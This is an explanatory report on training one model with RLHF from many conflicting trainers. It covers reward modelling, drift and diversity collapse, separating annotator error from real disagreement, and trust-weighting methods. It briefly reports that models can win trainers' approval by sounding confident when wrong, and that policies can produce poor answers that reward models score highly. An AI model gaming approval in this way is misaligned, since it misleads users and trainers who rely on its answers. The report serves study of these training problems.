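# Training one AI system on conflicting feedback from many people

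## How a model learns from many trainers and what instability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its responses. Few people can write down a rule for what makes an answer helpful or tactful, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and trains the system to produce responses that score well. By 2023 it had become the main way of fine-tuning large language models before release, as Casper, Davies and colleagues reported in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). The judgements come from paid annotators, specialists such as doctors, and ordinary users who click on the better of two replies. In this report, a "trainer" is anyone whose feedback changes the system.

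The modern form of the method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips from Atari games and simulated robots, and judged which clip was better. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious scoring rule.

### The feedback loop

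In a language model, the loop starts with the policy, the model's rule for choosing responses, which assigns a probability to each possible response. The policy produces two answers to the same prompt, and a trainer picks the better one. This choice is called a comparison. The developer then fits a reward model, a second model that scores each response, so that the answers trainers chose score higher than those they rejected. Next, the developer trains the policy to raise its average score, while a penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. The new policy answers the next prompts, trainers judge those answers, and the loop repeats.

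*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose engineers retrained the reward model each time a new batch of preference data came in. Each retraining improved the model's performance on the newest batch but did little for older ones, which suggests the batches captured rather different preferences.

Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a trainer prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

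P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 0.73, so A should win 73 comparisons out of 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result. A gap of zero gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training runs the formula backwards. If A wins 73 comparisons out of 100, the best-fitting gap is about 1. Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10% chance that the trainer answers at random, so even with an enormous gap, the trainer is predicted to pick the higher-scoring option only 95% of the time.

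The policy then has to maximise an objective with two parts:

average score of the policy's responses − τ × distance from the reference model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability and grows as they move apart. The number τ sets how heavily this distance is penalized. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the best policy, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(score/τ) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model gives each of the two responses above a probability of 50%, then with τ = 1 the new policy chooses A 73% of the time, the same share as the trainers did. With τ = 0.2 it chooses A 99.3% of the time.

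So a weak penalty turns a 73–27 split among trainers into near unanimity in the model. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives this result for standard RLHF and concludes that the method vastly overrepresents the majority when preferences conflict. A weak penalty can also turn a small error in the reward model into a large error in behaviour. Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption.

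### Where the conflict comes from

The Bradley–Terry formula has one score for each response, as if a single person had made every choice. The 73–27 split could mean that every trainer leans mildly towards A and would pick it about 73% of the time, or that 73 trainers always want A and 27 always want B. Both cases produce the same data, the same score gap of 1 and the same policy, but in the second case that policy fails more than a quarter of the people who trained it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard training treats annotators as interchangeable and any conflict between them as noise around a shared truth.

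Real trainers often disagree. Casper and colleagues collected figures from three well-known RLHF projects, in which two annotators, or an annotator and a researcher, agreed between 63% and 77% of the time. Flipping a coin would give 50%. People might disagree this often because they make mistakes, have unequal expertise, or have different tastes or values.

Annotators make mistakes when they are tired, rushed or paid by the item. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) also lists unclear instructions as a cause. Ordinary users work without the supervision that hired annotators get, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) expects casual users to choose between a stronger and a weaker model more or less at random. The clearest evidence of error comes from asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements three days later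 with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The test was small, and people were less consistent where they had only slightly preferred one response. But *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites similar findings, with annotators contradicting themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

If a person has a settled preference but misreports it one time in five, two of their answers to the same question will match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences and the same error rate would also agree 68% of the time. Agreement between 63% and 77% is therefore compatible with no difference in values, though it is also compatible with a large one.

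Unequal expertise causes a different kind of error, because trainers who lack the same knowledge tend to be wrong in the same direction. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people with unlimited time to check a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors. They also warn that models can win approval by sounding confident even when they are wrong. If most trainers cannot spot the mistake in a confident answer, the few who can will look like outliers. Liu and colleagues note that even the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

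People also disagree because their tastes and values differ. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) to represent the populations of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, participants chose among a balanced response, two responses from opposite ends of a scale of values, and a default response from one of Meta's Llama models. Preferences varied substantially within each country. Experts can disagree for similar reasons. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), on safety testing in mental health, traces the disagreement between experts to different professional frameworks and norms.

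These problems need different remedies. Collecting more comparisons averages out random slips. It doesn't correct shared ignorance, so there the developer has to find someone who knows the answer. More data doesn't resolve a conflict of values either, so somebody must decide what the model should do about it. Confusing these problems can do harm. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that methods that score annotators by how close they are to the consensus may discard valid judgements from minorities.

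### Drift, oscillation and collapse

Conflict among trainers is harder to handle because the training loop repeats, so the developer also has to track how the model's answers change over time. The basic method is to run the same test prompts after every update and plot the share of answers that have some feature, such as being brief.

Drift is a gradual change in behaviour, measured against a fixed test, that nobody decided on. For example, the share of brief answers might rise from 50% to 52%, 55% and then 59%, with no single jump large enough to raise an alarm. Small changes are hard to interpret because a model's answers vary even when the model has not changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which found large changes on several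 tasks. When the researchers put the same questions to the same version again, it still gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A change of a few points between two updates may be only this variation, but a trend that continues over many updates is harder to attribute to it.

The same paper describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Outsiders can measure such a change, but they cannot tell from the results whether the developer intended it or whether trainers' feedback caused it.

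Oscillation is behaviour that keeps swinging between alternatives over successive updates. On a chart, the swings do not die away, whereas a line that goes 50, 70, 58, 63, 61 has merely overshot. One possible cause is a preference cycle, in which most trainers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. When the policy mostly produces A, trainers compare other responses with A, and C wins. Training then moves the policy towards C, which loses to B, which loses to A. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that repeated training can circle like this indefinitely. They also simulated it on preference tables built from human ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset. On one cyclic table, the probabilities of four responses settled under cautious settings and kept swinging under aggressive ones. They built each table by picking a rating criterion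 at random for every pair of responses, so the simulation does not show how often cycles arise among real trainers.

Collapse is a loss of variety in which the policy puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response. It can happen even when trainers' opinions stay the same. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour brief answers over long ones, the policy starts out giving each equally often, and τ = 1. One round of training gives 60% brief answers. If the developer then makes this policy the new reference model and repeats the process with the same data, the odds of a brief answer multiply by 1.5 each round. Brief answers make up 88% of responses after five rounds and 98% after ten.

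A chart of average quality will not reveal collapse because, as *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains, each answer may be very good on its own. The developer also needs to chart the variety of answers. One useful measure is the effective number of kinds of answer, which is 4 when four kinds are equally common and about 1.2 when one of the four makes up 97% of the total.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied a measure like this to Olmo 3, a family of open models, drawing 16 answers per prompt across 15 tasks. The original model gave about 3.4 effective kinds of answer, and the finished versions gave about 1.8. For short stories the figure fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, while an AI judge preferred the finished versions' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The wording stayed varied, so a count of different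 words would not have shown the loss.

Their results also suggest that the feedback loop doesn't cause every case of collapse. In the version of Olmo 3 trained to reason at length, most of the loss of variety came from imitating example answers, before training on comparisons began. Some loss of variety is also desirable, such as when a model gives fewer wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

### Stable is not the same as good

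A policy that has fully collapsed barely changes, so a flat line on the chart does not prove that the system is healthy.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, study predictions that influence their own outcomes. They call a model stable if retraining it on the data that results from its own use returns the same model. The optimal model is the one with the lowest error on the data that results from its own use. The two can be different. In an example they repeat from earlier work, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. The best prediction is one half, with a squared error of 0.25. Retraining on that outcome moves the prediction to 1, which changes the outcome to 0. The prediction then keeps alternating between 0 and 1 with each retraining, because no stable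 model exists.

A model can also be stable without being one that anybody would want. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video platform that promotes the videos it expects people to watch. In an illustrative case of the paper's formula, a video's quality alone would earn one minute of viewing, and each minute the platform predicts adds 0.8 of a minute through promotion. If the initial prediction is zero, successive rounds of retraining predict 1 minute, then 1.8, then 2.44, and eventually settle at 5. At that point the prediction is exactly right and further retraining doesn't change it, but four of the five minutes come from the platform's own promotion.

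RLHF has a similar feedback path, because the policy writes the responses that trainers judge next. Casper and colleagues describe how features that the reward model overrates become more common in the feedback data, while features it underrates disappear. Once the policy stops producing alternatives, trainers have nothing better to choose and the error becomes hard to correct. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a severe form in which the policy produces poor answers with high scores, and retraining the reward model on those answers reinforces its mistakes. The paper calls this "alignment collapse", meaning a loss of quality, which is separate from the loss of variety defined above.

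A developer therefore needs evidence that is independent of training, such as a review by experts whose judgements were not used in it. Movement on the chart can also be the right response to trainers changing their minds.

### The order of decisions

The practical decisions come in a rough order, because most depend on the one before. The developer first works out how much of the disagreement is error and how much is real. This is needed to estimate fairly how far to trust each trainer, and that estimate helps in choosing whom to ask or follow on a given question. Careful, well-informed people will still disagree sometimes, so the developer needs a rule for combining their preferences into one training target. Some conflicts don't need such a rule, because a model can behave differently for different people. The developer therefore also has to decide what belongs in the model that all users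 share and what should apply only to one person or group.

The developer must also choose how strongly each update changes the policy and how quickly old feedback loses influence as trainers change. Finally, the developer decides whether to release an update or go back to an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025.

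## Telling mistakes from real disagreement

Averaging many trainers' choices removes random mistakes. If everyone shares a preference but misreports it one time in five, the majority of 25 trainers will be wrong less than once in a thousand comparisons. If instead nobody makes mistakes but one trainer in five prefers the other answer, the labels look the same, and the majority vote erases a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should check what the labels measure before combining them, because some answers reflect no preference.

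### Three explanations for a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of trainers pick a brief answer, A, over a long one, B. Every trainer might be torn and pick A with probability 0.6, or there might be two camps, with 60% of trainers always picking A and 40% always picking B. If each trainer answers only once, we can't tell which is true.

Asking each trainer the same question twice shows whether a 60/40 split comes from torn trainers or from two camps. If every trainer is torn and picks the majority answer 60% of the time, about 52% will give the same answer both times (0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52). If the trainers are in two camps with fixed views, all of them will.

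Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, add a third possibility, which is that some people have no preference but the form forces them to choose. If 20% of trainers want A and the other 80% toss a coin, A still gets 60%. The researchers proved that single anonymous choices reveal only the overall lean towards A, so no statistical method can tell these explanations apart without other data. A "no preference" button would expose the coin-tossers directly. For lasting differences between people, there is a formula:

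chance that two people disagree − chance that one person disagrees with their own earlier answer = V / 2

V, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between people's average answers when A counts as +1 and B as −1. It is zero when everyone has the same average. Dividing the left-hand side by the chance that two people disagree gives the share of disagreement that is persistent.

| Explanation | Choices for A | Same answer twice | Two people disagree | Share from lasting differences |
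|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is torn | 60% | 52% | 48% | 0% |
| Two camps | 60% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| 20% want A, 80% toss a coin | 60% | 60% | 48% | 17% |

Disagreement in real data will usually come from both mistakes and lasting differences between people. If two people disagree 40% of the time and one person contradicts their own earlier answer 25% of the time, lasting differences account for (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.40, or 37.5%, of the disagreement.

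### Asking the same person twice

In the three-day test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people picked the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore built their reward model from the clear preferences alone. However, each participant judged answers to their own questions, so the study measured how often people contradict themselves but not how often two people disagree about the same pair, and the formula requires both rates.

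Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 683 cases one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Averaging cannot remove errors that mostly go in one direction, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

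Repeat tests need many labels to diagnose a single comparison precisely. When the true values are 0.1 away from the cut-offs, Saravanan and colleagues' formulas require about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 61,000 single answers to guarantee a correct diagnosis 95% of the time. Those are worst-case figures, and in their simulations, where the differences were larger, 512 single answers and at most 64 repeats were enough. Even that is too many for most prompts, so a developer would normally repeat a small sample and average the results over similar comparisons.

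Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that standard estimators cannot use anonymous data to recover how much preferences vary between people. Knowing which pairs of labels came from the same person is enough, even if the labels concern different prompts, so people do not always need to label the same prompt twice. The easiest precaution is to store with every label an identifier for the person who gave it.

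A consistent answer can still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. When asked twice, an annotator with medical knowledge marks it true both times, and one without marks it false both times. A repeat test would therefore show two consistent groups. It would also show two groups if one trainer always took "helpful" to mean informative and another always took it to mean emotionally supportive.

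How long you wait before asking people again also matters. After an hour, they may remember what they said. After six months, some will have changed their minds, and the test will count that as error.

### Comparing several people on the same item

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has four annotators for each of about 10,000 pairs, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000. Annotators favoured different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference. The researchers examined 100 of these disagreements from each dataset and listed ten causes, several of which could apply to the same disagreement. Three of the researchers then classified another 50 disagreements from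 each dataset to check that they agreed with one another.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

An ambiguous prompt told the model to pretend to be a database server. In one answer the model described itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a server's command line. Both are reasonable readings of the prompt. Someone who prefers the second answer may choose it every time, so researchers who tested for mistakes by asking people to choose again would mistake the ambiguity for a difference in taste.

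Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. Their method doesn't fully support this, because they inferred the causes from the prompts and answers without asking the annotators. If annotators disagree about two answers of different lengths, a preference about length is a plausible reason, but a tired annotator's mistake might also explain the disagreement.

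Language models may be able to cheaply find the items that need several human judges. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human coders.

### Asking for reasons

Written explanations help a developer work out why annotators disagree. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, had four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and say whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The annotators wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, with the names removed.

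The annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations when they reviewed them. But counting each label once per sentence pair, 129 of the 878 labels had no explanation that its own writer still upheld, and the researchers counted these labels as errors. Keeping only the explanations that their own writers upheld raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement remained, and sentence pairs still had an average of 1.5 different labels. Earlier annotators had already disagreed about these sentence pairs, so ordinary data may contain fewer errors.

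Even a retracted label is not always a clear mistake. In one pair of sentences, the first says that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction and later rejected their own explanation for the label, but two of the other three annotators accepted it. The annotator may have corrected a mistake or been persuaded by a colleague's reasoning.

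*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also reports that the four annotators had different habits. For example, one chose "neither" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. These habits could reflect different judgement or different readings of the instructions.

Tick-box reasons seem to help less. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators chose from reasons such as "more accurate" or "more concise", but the link between choosing the same reason and agreeing on the answer was only borderline significant (p = 0.055). Reading behaviour was more informative. Annotators who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed more often, which suggests indecision.

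### Grouping people by expertise or background

If experts and non-experts disagree, the developer has reason to suspect a gap in knowledge. The MultiPref dataset can be used to look for such disagreements because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups preferred opposite responses in 9.2% of these pairs.

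That number has to be compared with a baseline. If all four people had the same 80% chance of picking the better answer, two unanimous pairs of people would contradict each other 11% of the time. The result would show that expertise matters only if experts and crowdworkers differed more than two randomly chosen groups do. The experts also disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs of answers, so they did not share a single view.

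Annotators' backgrounds are also a weak guide. *Who and What?* (2026) compared two statistical models of how people label text. Both models covered the same texts, the same guidelines and a similar mix of annotators, but only about half of the effects appeared in both. Much of the variation seemed to come from individuals' reactions to particular items. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that dividing people into finer groups makes the estimates less certain because each group has fewer people.

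Coarse groups can also hide a model's errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one that chooses an option 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates matches the overall average of 50% exactly but is wrong about both groups.

### Predicting a spread of scores

All these tests require extra labels or extra information about trainers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, look for disagreement in ordinary comparisons instead. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a trainer's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the trainer's identity, the instructions they followed or a lapse of attention.

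Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores. In the simpler version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the chance that A beats B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability and gives 0.5 at zero. Training looks for the means and variances that make the observed choices most likely. A second version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several fixed scores.

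One comparison cannot determine both the gap and the spread. From a 60/40 split, we can only infer that the gap divided by the spread is about 0.25, which could mean a gap of 0.25 and a spread of 1, or a gap of 2.5 and a spread of 10. The pattern across many comparisons narrows this down. In a simulation, ordinary options had values between 0 and 0.8, while risky options were worth either at least 1.6 or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. A risky option therefore won half of its comparisons, whether against the best ordinary options or the worst. No single score can produce that pattern, and the method correctly gave the risky options a wide spread.

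To estimate how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each response's scores)

The share of variation in scores due to hidden context, meaning information that the reward model lacks, is 1 − r². Suppose response A's scores have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and response B's have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1.5. The variance of the two means is 1 and the average variance within responses is also 1, so r² is 0.5 and hidden context accounts for half of the variation.

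The researchers tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others chose the less harmful one. The bell-curve version gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 when the two were mixed without giving the model the criterion behind each choice. The fixed-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three cases. Both versions detected the mixing, but the bell-curve version put the hidden share of the helpfulness data at 11%, while the fixed-score version put it at 37%. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing datasets than for estimating how much hidden context one contains.

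It also can't identify the hidden context. A wide spread may come from conflicting values or careless labelling, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous forced choices alone can't distinguish the two.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well reward models could identify pairs on which annotators' preferences strongly conflicted, using a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. The bell-curve method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.57 on the two datasets. Zhang and colleagues' own versions, which also learn from ties and from how strongly annotators felt, scored 0.58 to 0.65. That is good enough to choose items for a closer look, but not to settle individual cases.

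### Acting on the diagnosis

Saravanan and colleagues propose a simple rule. If many trainers have no preference, the developer should ask for more information or let the model abstain. If few trainers lack a preference, the developer should consider personalising the answer when V is high, and can safely average when V is low. They set both cut-offs at 0.15 in their simulations, but developers on a real project would have to choose their own based on how serious each mistake would be.

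A high V needs a further check before the developer personalises anything, because it may come from ignorance or a badly worded task. If people with relevant knowledge consistently disagree with everyone else, the developer should look for independent evidence of who is right and adjust the trust weights accordingly. If trainers' reasons show that they understood the prompt differently, it may be better for the model to ask the user what they meant. If the trainers understood "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions and collect the labels again.

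When people understand the task, know the relevant facts and still want different things, the developer should keep both preferences in the data. Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. Many of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues found were about length, and a model can give brief answers to one person and long ones to another. A disagreement about whether to refuse a dangerous request may need one rule for everyone.

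## Estimating how far to trust each trainer

Trainers who want the same thing can still differ in accuracy. For example, three people may all want to choose the more faithful of two summaries when only one of them has read the original document. A developer can allow for this with trust weights, which set how much each trainer's feedback moves the reward model and in which direction. Feedback with a weight of zero has no effect, and feedback with a negative weight counts as evidence for the opposite choice.

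### Weighting votes by accuracy

If the developer knows how accurate each trainer is, the best weights follow from a formula. Nitzan and Paroush published it in 1982, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts. When trainers make their mistakes independently, the rule that is right most often is a vote weighted by log-odds:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that the trainer is right. Suppose a trainer who is right 90% of the time says A, and two trainers who are right 60% of the time say B. The first has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20. The other two have weights of 0.41 each, or 0.81 together, so A wins by 1.39. The probability that A is right is therefore 1 / (1 + e^(−1.39)), or 0.8. Adding up the accuracies instead would have picked B, by 1.2 to 0.9.

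Outvoting the stronger trainer would take six of the weaker ones. A trainer who answers by tossing a coin has a weight of zero. A trainer who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20 and is as informative as the best trainer, provided the developer knows to reverse their answers.

The formula is less reliable when its assumptions fail. If the two weaker trainers share a misconception and always answer alike, they should count as one vote, and the probability of A rises to 0.86. Small samples also distort the weights. A trainer who gets their first four answers right has an observed accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which gives an estimated accuracy of 5/6 and a weight of 1.6.

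### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Most feedback has no answer key to check trainers against. But if trainers make mistakes independently, a developer can estimate how often each is right from how often they agree with one another. Two trainers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of comparisons (0.9² + 0.1²), and each agrees with a 60% trainer on 58%. Only accuracies of 90%, 90% and 60%, or of 10%, 10% and 40%, would produce these agreement rates. To choose between the two sets, the developer has to assume that most trainers do better than chance.

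The classic procedure alternates between guessing the answers and scoring the trainers. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Dawid and Skene (1979). In the example, the developer starts by treating the majority answer to each comparison as correct. The trainers score 91%, 91% and 67% against those guesses. The weakest trainer's score is too high because their vote helped decide the majority. The developer then turns the scores into log-odds weights, recalculates how likely each answer is, and scores the trainers again, giving partial credit where the answer is uncertain. The scores are now 90%, 90% and 61%, and further rounds bring the last one to 60%.

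Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, adapted this Bayesian approach to an agent that is still learning. Their agent played a small version of Pac-Man while trainers marked its moves right or wrong. The game score gave the agent some evidence of its own about which moves were good. From that evidence and the feedback so far, the method calculates the probability P that a move was the best one available, and then the trainer's accuracy on that move:

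accuracy = (P × approvals + (1 − P) × disapprovals) / (approvals + disapprovals)

If P is 0.9 and a trainer has approved the move four times and disapproved once, their accuracy is (3.6 + 0.1) / 5, or 0.74. A running average over many moves gives the trainer's overall accuracy. The method combines the trainers' feedback by multiplying the probabilities it implies, which is equivalent to adding log-odds.

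The researchers tested this with eight simulated trainers whose accuracies ranged from 20% to 90%. All eight estimates converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than it did without feedback or when it assumed that every trainer was 80% accurate. In separate tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer with 20% accuracy helped about as much as one with 80% accuracy.

A chatbot has no game score against which to check its trainers. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) therefore scores each trainer by agreement with the trainers' combined answer, and gives more credit when that answer is more certain. If the combined evidence favours an answer by 80% to 20%, agreeing with it earns 0.6 of a point. Early trust estimates are poor, so the method starts with a simple weighted vote and shifts towards the full Bayesian calculation as evidence accumulates. It assumes that more than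 half of the trainers do better than chance.

### Trust weights that can turn negative

These methods compare trainers who judged the same items, but on a live chatbot most responses get feedback from only one person. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proposes TriTrust-PBRL, which works without shared items. It fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons while learning a trust weight for each trainer. The reward model links trainers who never judged the same pair, because each person's comparisons affect the scores of similar responses that others judged.

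The method adds the trust weight of trainer k, written α_k, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(trainer k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k × (r(A) − r(B))))

When A's score is 1 higher than B's, a trainer with a trust weight of 1 picks A 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a weight of 0 and 27% for a weight of −1. The weight multiplies the score gap, so under this model even a good trainer makes more mistakes on close pairs than on obvious ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure would leave out.

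Training adjusts each trust weight by gradient descent, in proportion to

sum over the trainer's comparisons of (choice − predicted chance of A) × (r(A) − r(B))

where the choice is 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose the score gap is 2 and every trainer's weight is currently 0.5. The model then predicts that each of them will pick A 73% of the time. The average push per comparison depends on what they really do:

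| Trainer | Picks A | Average push on trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 88% | +0.30 |
| Random | 50% | −0.46 |
| Opposed | 12% | −1.22 |

The reliable trainer's weight rises. The random trainer's weight shrinks and tends to stay near zero, because updates push it back up if it falls below zero. The opposed trainer's weight becomes negative, and the reward model then counts each of their choices as evidence against the option they chose.

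Only the product of trust and score gap affects the fit, so doubling every weight and halving every gap would leave the fit unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues fix the scale by keeping the weights between −1 and 1 and dividing them by the largest. They also reduce low-trust trainers' influence on the reward model more than the formula does. In a simulated walking task with two reliable trainers, two random ones and one opposed, the full method scored about 950, compared with about 550 without this extra reduction.

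### Why the majority decides the direction

Even after the scale is fixed, the data do not determine the sign. If every score and every trust weight changes sign, their products stay the same, and so does the fit to the data. But the reliable trainers then have negative weights, and a policy trained on the reversed scores would aim for the worst responses. Hosseini and colleagues proved that if trainers' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine everything except this sign and a harmless constant added to all the scores. The proof does not cover their own experiments, because the comparisons in those did not overlap.

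TriTrust-PBRL starts with equal trust in every trainer and a score of zero for every response, and this starting point determines whether the scores move in the right direction. Because the scores don't yet differ, there is no basis for trusting one trainer over another, so the first update is an ordinary fit in which each trainer has the same influence. If three trainers are reliable and one is opposed, the scores move in the right direction. The reliable trainers then agree with the scores and gain trust, which moves the scores further in that direction. With one reliable trainer and three opposed, the scores move in the wrong direction and the same process keeps them there.

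A large random start breaks this link, because the scores already rank the responses before anyone has given feedback. Trainers who happen to agree with that arbitrary ranking gain trust first. Hosseini and colleagues compared the two starts in simulations with a known correct answer, running each case 200 times:

| Trainers | Correct direction, start from zero | Correct direction, large random start |
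|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

The scores do not have to start at exactly zero. When they started a small or moderate random distance from zero, the method still found the correct direction at least 92% of the time when reliable trainers outnumbered opposed ones.

The researchers also tried all 66 possible mixes of reliable, random and opposed trainers in groups of ten. Starting from zero, the method was right in about 99% of runs when reliable trainers outnumbered opposed ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. Random trainers made little difference except near a tie. The reliable-majority condition therefore requires only that reliable trainers outnumber opposed ones, not that they make up half of the total.

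A developer who can't count on a reliable majority needs some trusted judgements from outside the crowd. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied how a manager can pick out good items when only a fraction of the raters are reliable and the rest may be hostile. They proved that the manager has to rate only a limited number of items personally, however large the crowd is.

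TriTrust-PBRL needs outside evidence only to determine the sign of its reward model. If the correctly oriented model would get 80% of comparisons right, the reversed one would get 20%. Eleven comparisons with known answers would identify the correct direction about 99% of the time.

### Results with simulated robots and real people

Hosseini and colleagues also tested their method, TriTrust-PBRL, on simulated robots with four simulated trainers, one of whom always favoured the worse behaviour. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for training on the true reward. PEBBLE, the standard method it builds on, weights all trainers equally, and its success rate stayed near zero. RIME, which filters out suspicious comparisons one by one, succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. In a running task, TriTrust-PBRL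 scored about 800 and the best competing method scored 570.

When the fourth trainer answered at random, the gaps were smaller. An opposed trainer could be more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons in the walking task, a group with two reliable trainers, two random ones and one opposed one scored 533. Replacing the opposed trainer with a third random one lowered the score to 263.

These simulations favor the method because the opposed trainer was consistently opposed, which few real people are. The researchers also note that the rival methods were not designed for such a trainer. In a further simulation, a trainer who reversed only half of their answers got a weight near zero, so the method gained nothing from their feedback.

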